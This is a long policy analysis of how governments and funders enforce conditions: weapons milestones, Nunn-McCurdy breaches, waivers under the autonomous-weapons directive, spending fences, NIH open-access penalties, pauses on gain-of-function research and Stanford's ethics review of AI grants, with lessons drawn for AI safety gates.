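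LaPlante had little room to refuse. Since 2016 Congress has required the Air Force to keep at least 400 land-based nuclear missiles deployed, and Air Force officials said they saw no viable way to extend the Minuteman's life in the long term. The department was partly responsible for its lack of options. An independent study it commissioned in 2021 had recommended assessing a life extension, but a 2022 policy review endorsed the Sentinel and dismissed the alternatives as riskier and more expensive. GAO warns that the Air Force may now have to run the old missiles until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, because the Sentinel is late. General Dale White, who oversees the program, replied that GAO's account "does not reflect where we are today" (Defense One, 2026).

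Losing the milestone approval changed the design. The Air Force had planned to refit 450 old silos but now intends to build new ones, which the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* says will avoid the unpredictable costs and hazards of excavating 450 unique structures. The Army Corps of Engineers will reportedly manage some of the construction in place of Northrop Grumman. A separate GAO report identified other faults for the Air Force to correct before it regained approval, including the lack of a single master schedule for the project.

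Funding continued, however, while the program had no Milestone B approval. The department requested $4.6 billion for it for the 2027 fiscal year, and Northrop Grumman kept making rocket motors for the first flight tests and building a prototype silo. The Air Force planned to regain approval by the end of 2026 and expects the first missiles to be ready in the early 2030s, rather than in 2029 as originally planned. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were not yet ready. The decision was still pending on December 5, 2026, but an official described it as near, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026).

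### Milestones that slip while the delivery date stays put

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 programs, including 75 major ones. The major programs now expect to take just over 12 years on average from their start to "initial operational capability", the point at which some military units can use and maintain the weapon. The true average is probably higher, because this one leaves out six programs that have not set a new date, most of them after long delays. The 43 programs that have reached this point took about 11 years.

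In the previous year's assessment, six programs had pushed back their first delivery of a usable weapon by more than a year. In 2026 only two did so officially, but eight others postponed steps that have to come before delivery, such as operational testing or the decision to begin full production. If a test slips by a year and the delivery date doesn't change, the program has a year less to fix any problems found in the test. GAO doubts that such delivery dates are realistic and expects the 12-year average to rise.

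A fixed delivery date helps a program stay funded by making it appear to be on schedule. GAO's June 2026 report describes programs that pass early reviews by relying on "paperwork and promises rather than actual product performance". This is close to paper compliance, though the motive may often be optimism rather than deceit. Budget rules add to the pressure because officials have to secure funding years ahead, before they understand the program well, and they worry about losing money they don't commit quickly.

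### The middle tier as a way around Milestone B

A program can also begin through the "middle tier of acquisition", which the department uses to build prototypes or field weapons within five years. The law excludes these programs from the definition of a major program, whatever they cost. The Nunn-McCurdy limits therefore do not apply to them, and they can start building prototypes before passing Milestone B. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 largest of these programs. Seven programs with budgets as large as a major program's joined this route in the latest year.

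The route suits technology that already works. The F-15EX fighter entered it with all its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is an updated version of a jet the Air Force has flown for decades, so it would probably have gone well on either route.

Of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, some of them only at technology readiness level 3 or 4. GAO tracked eight programs that remain in the middle tier, and seven still have immature technologies. GAO's earlier *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined seven programs that had started with immature technology and since finished the middle tier. None was ready for production or fielding when it finished.

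Eleven programs began without identifying their critical technologies, the new or unproven parts on which the weapon depends, so they had not established what they needed to check. The Army did not identify the critical technologies of its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the program joined the middle tier, and several turned out to be immature.

Suppose a program manager has a promising engine at level 4. Under the old Milestone B rules, the manager had to wait until the engine worked in a relevant environment, or ask for a waiver that Congress would see in the budget. In the middle tier, the manager can hire a contractor and start building prototypes at once. The program may still come to Milestone B five years later, but by then its workforce, its supporters in Congress and the large sum already spent make it harder to refuse. The middle tier therefore raises V0, the value of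 the outside option in the earlier model, and the gatekeeper at Milestone B loses leverage over programs that could have started in that tier.

The time saved can also be lost later. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines moved from the middle tier to the standard route and now expects to deliver a first capability 14 years after it began, longer than the average for major programs.

Programs enter the middle tier with immature technology partly because of the department's policy. The policy describes the tier as unsuitable for programs that focus mainly on developing technology, but it also allows programs to use the route to speed up a capability's maturation, and it sets no minimum readiness level. GAO recommended that programs on fast routes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation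 as open. Under such a rule, the department would probably need somewhere else to send immature projects, because GAO also found that it lacks a good way to mature technology outside its weapons programs. The November 2025 reform encourages wider use of the middle tier but also proposes technology maturation plans as a check on the programs that use it.

### Bonuses for late work

At each milestone, the department decides whether a program continues. It also uses smaller gates within contracts, such as fees that a contractor is supposed to earn only for good performance. In December 2005, GAO reported that the department had paid billions of dollars in such fees regardless of how the programs turned out. Congress responded the next year by ordering the department to link the fees to results.

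The F-35 fighter program shows that a fee can have that link and still reward poor work. In recent years the program paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve on-time delivery, but the terms let a contractor deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. The problem was the terms officials wrote, not a waived condition or an overlooked breach, so even perfect enforcement would have rewarded late delivery.

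### Do the reviews work before anyone sees them?

The system's defenders can fairly object that cancellations are a poor measure of success, because program managers who fear a review will fix problems before it takes place. A perfectly effective gate might never lead to a cancellation. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, set up a "trip wire" to examine growing costs before they reach the legal limit, so that a program can still change course. Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that leaders sometimes cut costs or drop features between the first warning and the formal finding of a breach.

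Breaches have become rarer. They averaged about 5.7 a year from 1997 to 2009, and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012. The timing fits the stricter law of 2009, but budgets also tightened, fewer new programs started and cost estimates improved. The Congressional Research Service found few analysts who credited the act itself. From 2018, the middle tier may also have lowered the count, because even costly programs on that route are exempt from the limits.

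Cancellation can also be the wrong decision. If the country needs a weapon and a redesign can rescue it, the best available response may be to certify the program and withdraw its milestone approval. Sentinel's new silos are a reasonable example. But the department approved Sentinel for development in 2020 on a plan to refit the old silos, and a better review then might have caught the problem before the contractor spent several years on the design.

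Officials do end failing programs by other means, but often late. The Space Force cancelled OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, in April 2026, after development had taken more than 13 years and cost over $7 billion. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two in November 2025. It had ordered six before the design was complete. The department seems to end programs mostly when they have become impossible to justify.

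Comparisons between programs offer better evidence than counts of cancellations, and they suggest that the conditions are sensible. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, compared the Air Force programs that had extreme cost growth with those that had the least. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the extreme cases typically had "premature approval of Milestone B" and a poor program structure. GAO's work on the middle tier supports the same conclusion. Neither comparison is an experiment. An approval is easy to call premature once costs have soared, and programs with immature technology are often more ambitious and might have struggled under any rules. Still, the evidence favours waiting for working technology, and the problem is mainly that gatekeepers approve programs without it.

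GAO's preferred alternative comes from private industry. GAO studied 14 companies known for developing good products and found that they review the case for each product at least every six months. They also hold back the largest sums until they have a validated design for a basic version that customers would want. GAO chose the companies partly for their success, so the study isn't evidence of how many failed firms did the same. But a company that stops a project after six months has lost much less than a department that stops one after 13 years, which makes stopping easier.

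### What carries over to AI safety

A weapons program has its own reasons to meet most of these conditions eventually, because the Air Force needs missiles that work. An AI developer may have less reason to meet a safety condition. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical answers can still attract customers, and a model that helps with cyberattacks may do so because it is very good at programming. Technology readiness levels wouldn't reveal either problem, since they measure whether a system works, not whether it is safe. A gate on AI safety would therefore probably meet more resistance than the weapons gates have, and their record is already mixed.

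Cost is also much easier to measure than danger. Congress could write a 25% limit into law because cost has an agreed unit, but programs still escaped the limit by revising baselines or changing their orders. AI safety tests have no comparable unit, and a developer that chose its own test would have at least as much room to adjust it. The 2006 amendment suggests a partial remedy, which is to record the original standard and measure every later version against it.

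The department's power to override cancellation is perhaps the most relevant feature for AI. Nunn-McCurdy has a numerical trigger, a default of cancellation and a written list of tests, but the department that wants the weapon makes the final judgment. An AI company whose chief executive can approve a release after a failed safety test has much the same arrangement. POGO proposes requiring explicit approval from Congress to continue a program after a critical breach. This would move the decision outside the department, although legislators with a weapons factory in their district might be no stricter.

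The middle tier suggests that a safety condition limited to products labelled "frontier models" would give a developer a reason to release the same system as a research preview or a pilot. A funder can reduce this risk by basing the condition on what the system can do or how much it costs, rather than on its label.

An AI safety gate would need a different timetable. Allowing 255 days between the first warning and a decision makes some sense for a missile that takes 12 years to build, but an AI developer could release a new model and replace it in that time. The gate would therefore have to hold back the release until the review was finished, whereas Sentinel's contractor kept working throughout its review.

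## Approval of military AI, waivers and spending limits set by Congress

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires a separate approval beyond the ordinary milestones for weapons that choose their own targets. The conditions for this approval concern safety more than cost. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

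The directive is a policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. In 2026 the President ordered a rewrite, while senators tried to put the directive's review into law.

### Which weapons need approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. For example, an Army drone that hunts tanks is semi-autonomous, and needs no senior approval, if a soldier selects the particular formation of tanks it will attack. If the soldier instead tells it to attack any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, it is autonomous, because selecting a type of target doesn't count as selecting a target.

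The autonomous version needs approval twice. Before formal development (Milestone B for a major program), the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before it is fielded for operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. If later changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take the weapon outside the original approval, it must go through both reviews again.

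Some autonomous weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that a ship's crew uses to shoot down incoming missiles, because an attack may come too fast for people to pick each target. The same exemption covers the defence of bases and deployed drones, as long as the system fires at equipment and an operator can step in. Weapons that disable equipment without lethal or physical force are also exempt. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms.

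The military service that wants the weapon seems to make the initial judgment about whether an exemption applies. Department guidance must require the service to document that judgment, but the directive does not require it to seek the working group's advice, so the process is close to self-attestation. The exemptions also depend on how the service intends to use the weapon, so the same tank-hunting drone could be exempt for one use and need approval for another. Commanders may not later put an exempt weapon to a use that needs approval without getting it, but enforcing this rule depends on someone noticing the change.

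*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definitions, software that recommends targets would probably avoid senior review if an officer approves each one, even with only a few seconds to do so.

### What the officials check

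The early review concerns designs and plans, and the later one asks for evidence.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Testing | There is a plan for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
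| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or request further input from an operator.

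These rules close part of the gap that the middle tier opened in ordinary weapons buying. The testing requirements apply whichever acquisition route a program takes, and "fielding" explicitly includes middle-tier programs and prototypes that go into operational use. A service therefore can't avoid the later review by calling its weapon a prototype.

But the directive's conditions contain no numbers. It sets no maximum rate of attacks on the wrong target, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is deliberately flexible, because the US government holds that the right level varies between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, since defending a ship from missiles differs from hunting vehicles near a town. But it also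 means two groups of officials could both follow the directive and still disagree on whether to approve a weapon.

### Waivers and an almost invisible record

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive those reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the service must still test the weapon and obtain a legal review, which other parts of the directive also require.

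Outsiders can't tell how many weapons officials have approved or refused under the directive, or how many waivers the Deputy Secretary has granted. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. By contrast, breaches and cancellations under the Nunn-McCurdy Act are counted publicly, so one can roughly estimate how often the gatekeeper refuses.

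In 2023, a specialist told Breaking Defense that it had not been clear under the old directive whom to approach or how to start a review, a problem the revision was meant to fix. This is weak evidence that reviews were uncommon in the directive's first decade. Even a published count would be hard to interpret. Few reviews might mean that the services were building few autonomous weapons, that they were classifying them as exempt, or that designers were keeping a human in the loop to avoid the paperwork. In the last case, the review requirement would have changed designs even if no weapon was ever refused approval.

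Congress may know more than the public about the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, because a 2024 law requires the Department of Defense to report on both to the defence committees every year through 2029.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The department's January 2026 AI strategy created a much broader waiver power. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and security authorisation (formal permission to run software on military networks) among the "blockers" to faster adoption. Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, so the board can apparently waive the directive's testing rules, which the Deputy Secretary's waiver leaves in place.

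The department argues that falling behind a rival is more dangerous than fielding an imperfect system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes a similar case, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The argument has some merit, because troops can die while a working defence against drones awaits approval, and the US government has argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less harm to civilians. Some requirements are surely out of date, and waiving those does not reduce safety.

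Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, objects that the arrangement makes governance a negotiable exception. A program manager who expects a difficult test can ask the board to remove it instead of preparing for it. As in the earlier model, a manager who expects a waiver has less reason to do the work needed to pass.

The disagreement is largely about whether the board can tell a useless requirement from a useful one before anyone has carried it out. This is easy for a duplicate form but much harder for a test, because the test's value depends on faults that nobody has found yet, while the delay it causes is obvious to everyone at the meeting. A board that exists to remove barriers will probably give more weight to the delay.

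The administration's NSPM-11 includes a tighter waiver than the directive's waiver for autonomous weapons. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them make exceptions for up to a year, a time limit the directive's waiver lacks. The head of the agency must report each exception to the White House in writing within 30 days.

### The missed deadline for a new directive

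President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The order calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable, controllable and rigorously tested, so it doesn't settle whether the new version should be looser.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the timetable a week later. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop, he warned that a hasty revision could lead to accidental attacks on US or allied troops, and that host countries might respond by restricting American bases. He also suggested that an adversary might trigger such an attack by manipulating a weapon the department had fielded too soon. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*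 for updating the existing definitions.

The deadline passed, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. If the department changes it, a law passed in 2023 requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. The department wouldn't need Congress's consent, even to weaken the rule.

### From notification to a review in law

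Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09 or any successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

This duty somewhat discourages waivers, because an official has to give the reason in writing to people who may later hold a hearing about it. But it doesn't block a waiver, and the weapon could be in use before the committees read the notice. If the Barrier Removal Board set aside one of the directive's tests under its own authority, the department could also argue that it had no duty to report the waiver because the waiver wasn't issued "under" the directive.

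In June 2026, a few months into the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a bill that would write a review into law. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a service would need approval before prototyping as well as before formal development. An approval would last three years. Weapons exempt under the old directive would generally need a review too, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied.

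The bill would let an under secretary temporarily waive only the updated legal review, in response to a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The text allows a waiver "for longer than one year", which is probably a drafting error for "no longer than one year".

In other respects the bill is weaker than the directive. Only the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology, would have to approve a weapon. That official would have to consult the vice chairman before the weapon is fielded, but the under secretary for policy would lose the power to refuse. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would also count as approved. This might let through a software update that changes the weapon's behaviour unexpectedly, although the bill separately requires testing of later changes.

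The bill gives Congress a veto only over exemptions for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary could grant one if a review found the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. Courts might strike down this veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

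On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons–Reed text in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, with the Republican majority's agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and bar the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would put the department's operational testing office in charge of checking that the weapons work as expected. But the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make it hard for the office to detect sham compliance, even with a legal duty to look for it.

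The bill's progress has depended on matters unrelated to AI. According to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. A House subcommittee draft had included its own section on updating the policy for autonomous systems, alongside one on deploying AI models rapidly, according to the House Armed Services Committee. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leaders might release a final text within days. It was still unclear whether that text would contain the Senate's review.

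### Spending fences

A deadline without a penalty is easy to miss, as the late rewrite of the directive suggests. A spending fence adds a penalty because the department loses the use of the fenced money if it does nothing. An official who spends the money anyway may also violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not authorised and carries penalties for individuals.

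The defence act for fiscal year 2021 barred the Navy from spending procurement funds on its medium and large unmanned ships, or inviting companies to bid for detailed design, until the program had passed Milestone B. One condition for passing was that the propulsion and electrical systems run on land for 720 continuous hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. This is a sensible requirement for a ship that may have no crew to fix its engine. It's also hard to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an engine that stops on day 12 has failed. But the condition covered mechanical reliability, and a ship could meet it even if its navigation software was unsafe.

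More often, a fence makes funding depend on giving Congress a document. In 2003 Congress threatened to cut off research money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining program, unless it received a report within 90 days, and the report arrived on time. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary of Defense's office until lawmakers received, among other things, unedited video of strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. The sum is tiny compared with the defence budget, but withholding it affects senior officials directly.

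The 2003 report is only weak evidence that fences speed up reporting, since the Pentagon might have met the deadline anyway. A better test would compare many fenced and unfenced reports that Congress requested in the same year. Even that comparison could mislead, because Congress probably fences the reports it wants most or those it expects officials to resist. A report that arrives on time may also contain very little, so the Pentagon could satisfy a fence on a safety report without making the weapon safer. Requiring the weapon to pass a test before the money is released would give the Pentagon a reason to fix it.

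### Rules the department can change and rules it can't

The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews, and the Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive much of the rest. In each case, the decision-maker works for the organisation that wants the weapon. If Congress moved a test from the directive into law, the department could not rewrite or waive it unless Congress allowed that. The board's waiver power does not extend to statutory requirements.

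This protection is only partial. Congress can loosen its own rules, as it did with the Milestone B certification in 2024. A law can also contain a generous waiver, like the one that has let most programs continue after a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach. Mistakes in a statute also take longer to correct, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. Congress could reduce that problem by specifying in law who must approve a weapon and requiring independent testing, while leaving the details of the tests to the department.

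The department may also be able to proceed when Congress doesn't act. In September 2026 the Secretary of Defense announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Creating such a command requires a statute. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an internal memo of November 30 as saying that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The department might use these existing powers to build much of the organisation before Congress approves it. Refusing permission would then achieve little unless Congress also withheld the money.

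## Safety and ethics conditions on research grants

Congress restricts money one clause at a time, but a research funder can attach the same condition to thousands of grants. Many university laboratories need the next instalment to pay their staff, so they usually have poor alternatives to accepting the condition. Open-access rules, which require researchers to make their papers free to read, show how funders can use this leverage. These rules have nothing to do with safety, but several funders adopted similar ones and enforced them differently, and outsiders can count the results.

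### Open-access rules with and without a penalty

Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto (2018) compared 12 funders in North America and Europe that require open access. Of almost 1.3 million papers published over nine years, 62% were free to read, according to *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research*. In 2016 the share was 90% for papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health or the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, but 55% for those funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. Canada's social science funder had the lowest share, about 23%, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory.

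Larivière and Sugimoto concluded that funders with low compliance rates enforced their rules less and gave researchers less help in following them. NIH and Wellcome both require researchers or journals to deposit papers in a dedicated online archive, and both have threatened to withhold money. The other ten funders did not require a deposit at the time of publication. The social science figure is a poor comparison because medical researchers were already more used to sharing papers through public archives.

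Even the gap between the two medical agencies is probably smaller than it looks. Larivière and Sugimoto used software to find free copies, and such software can miss nearly a quarter of them. Scaffidi, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) checked 851 CIHR papers by hand in *Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* and found free copies of about 79% of those published in 2016, not 55%. A hand count might raise NIH's figure too, but not above 100%, so NIH's real lead was probably between 10 and 20 percentage points.

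CIHR also loosened its rule in 2015, so that researchers no longer had to archive a paper as soon as it came out. By the hand count, the open-access share fell from 79.6% in 2014 to 70.3% in 2017. However, the share rose and fell in between, and Scaffidi and colleagues found no significant difference between the first two years and the last two. The change may have had little effect because CIHR barely enforced the rule.

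NIH is a better test because it tightened its policy in steps. From May 2005 to December 2007, it only asked researchers to deposit their papers, and it received 19% of the papers it wanted. Congress then made deposit compulsory. In the first five months, from April 2008, NIH received an estimated 56% of papers each month, according to the Federal Register (2009). So the legal requirement roughly tripled the deposit rate before NIH began holding back grant renewals, but many papers were still missing.

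Many NIH grants run for several years, and the researcher files a progress report before each additional year's funding arrives. In November 2012, NIH announced in *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* that software would check the publications listed in that report and automatically email the researcher if one was missing from NIH's public access archive. NIH would then delay the next award until the researcher fixed the problem or gave a satisfactory explanation. It gave the example of a paper whose sole author had died before processing the manuscript.

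The penalty applied to awards starting from July 1, 2013. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) quotes a Nature report that authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive that May, far more than usual. NIH had earlier estimated that it funded about 80,000 papers a year, or fewer than 7,000 a month, so researchers were probably clearing a backlog. They acted before the first affected awards were due to start, apparently because they believed NIH would enforce the penalty.

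Better tools explain some of the improvement. In January 2013 NIH gave universities a database of their papers that did not comply with its public access policy. Librarians at George Washington University used it to find and help the researchers responsible, and the university's compliance rate rose from 73% to 92% within four months, according to Levett, in *Helping Principal Investigators Comply with the NIH Public Access Policy*. The penalty, under which a missing paper could delay a colleague's grant, arrived at almost the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. It also gave the librarians much more reason to chase missing papers.

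This condition was unusually easy to enforce. Real compliance takes very little effort (C in the earlier model) because the researcher only has to upload a manuscript that already exists. Software looks up every paper, so pretending to comply is hardly possible, and d, the chance of detection, is close to 1. NIH staff also don't have to cancel anyone's research, since NIH holds the next payment until the researcher responds. Since July 2025, NIH has required researchers to deposit a paper as soon as a journal accepts it, where it used to allow a delay of up to 12 months, according to NC State University Libraries' *National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*.

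Not all other agencies copied this enforcement. In 2019, GAO found that 11 of 19 US agencies had not fully set up ways to ensure researchers complied with open-access rules. Officials blamed a lack of resources and the difficulty of tracking papers. Agencies will find it much harder to check whether an experiment is safe than whether a paper is online.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

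Some virologists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, partly to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported creating versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might copy the method.

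In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary laboratory mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test drugs and vaccines needed a mouse and a version of the virus that could infect it. Adapting a virus to mice can make it more harmful to them without making it more dangerous to people, but the pause still covered this work because its wording applied to mammals in general.

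The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a review framework in December 2017. If NIH staff judged that a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, they had to refer it to an HHS committee before funding it. The committee weighed the possible benefits against the risks and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question.

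By 2022 the committee had reviewed only three projects, partly because the definition covered only pathogens likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, and excluded work such as disease surveillance and vaccine development. A virus not yet shown to infect people could therefore fall outside the definition, even if the experiment was meant to test whether it could infect them. In January 2023 GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for "reasonably anticipated" because funding agencies could interpret the phrase differently.

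The best-known dispute involves EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that used part of an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the work fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. It also said the viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the covid-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

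NIH's grant to EcoHealth included a numerical stop rule, which is more than most funders require. But the rule relied on EcoHealth to report its own breach, and NIH took years to learn of it. HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in 2024 and, in January 2025, barred it from new awards for five years, a severe penalty that came long after the experiments.

Many virologists defend the small number of referrals, arguing that most experiments that change how a virus behaves are low-risk and that laboratories already work under biosafety rules. For example, researchers may weaken a virus in one respect while strengthening it in another, or make it grow better in cells to produce a vaccine. On this view, three reviews might be about right, because very few projects could plausibly create a pandemic virus. The virologists may be right, but the count alone can't show it, because NIH staff decided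 which proposals to refer and the public had no list of those they considered but did not refer. NIH also funded the work it was screening, so its staff had some reason to read the definition narrowly.

On May 5, 2025, a day before a broader Biden administration policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States until a replacement policy was ready. The order also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries judged to have inadequate oversight, and called for grant terms under which a violator could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

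The new definition was broad, and NIH asked researchers to identify which of their own projects met it. By that summer, NIH had flagged dozens of projects that might be covered, including some on tuberculosis, which already spreads among people and kills over a million a year. Researchers objected that some of the flagged projects were ordinary research on how bacteria resist drugs. The White House had 120 days to write the replacement policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one, so researchers could not meet the condition for restarting their work.

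The narrow 2017 definition let almost all research proceed without additional review, while the broad 2025 definition delayed both useful and risky research. A funder could reduce this problem by using a broad definition to select proposals for a quick outside screening, then fully reviewing only the few that seem dangerous. A laboratory with private or foreign money could still continue its research, since each of these rules depends on federal funding.

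### Stanford's review of AI research

Funders could ask AI researchers to describe the dangers of their own work, but an earlier attempt in nanoscience had discouraging results. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council once required applicants for nanoscience grants to list the risks of their research. Very few applicants discussed effects on the environment and none discussed future effects on society, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Most listed fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety.

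Stanford University adds a panel that reads the answers and can ask for better ones. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). US universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the research. A project that trains a model on public data may need no ethics review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who helped design the Stanford process, describe it and its first year in *ESR*.

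Applicants attach a statement to their proposal, usually about a page long for a small grant. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other countries, and explain how their research design will reduce those risks. The organisers added the requirement to explain this after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. HAI first judges the scientific merit of each proposal and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.

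At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. The panel clears some at once and asks the other applicants to respond. The exchange takes one to two weeks, and the researchers' written replies, including any commitments, become part of their statement, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. HAI then releases the money. HAI makes the final decision, so the panel can recommend a refusal but can't impose one.

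In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41. The review still had an effect, because 16 teams had to give better answers before they got their money, but no team had yet seen what would happen if it refused.

The commitments varied in strength. One team planned an AI tutor, and the panel asked whether it might replace teachers or concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep enrolled. The researchers promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with diverse groups of students, and somebody could later check both promises. Another team was building sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer might use for surveillance. The team added a commitment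 to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper, which might influence other engineers but wouldn't stop such an employer.

The panel also raised ethical issues that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 seed proposals, including 18 of the 25 that it didn't send back. Without the panel, the statements might have resembled the British risk lists. Fourteen of the statements discussed matters that existing review boards already cover, such as consent and data security. The panellists suggested specific ways to reduce a risk in only six cases.

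### What the researchers' answers can show

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the seed grants and received responses from 23 of the 35 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required. The review had influenced the design of their project, according to 58% of respondents and 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back.

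This is weak evidence that the review changed the research. The published version of the study (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, in *Ethics and Society Review*) gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the main figure, from 37% to 77%, because few people answered. If the review had no influence on the 12 projects that didn't respond, the true share would be about four in ten. Researchers may also have exaggerated the influence out of politeness to colleagues who had just reviewed their work, or because they were embarrassed to admit that an ethics review made no difference.

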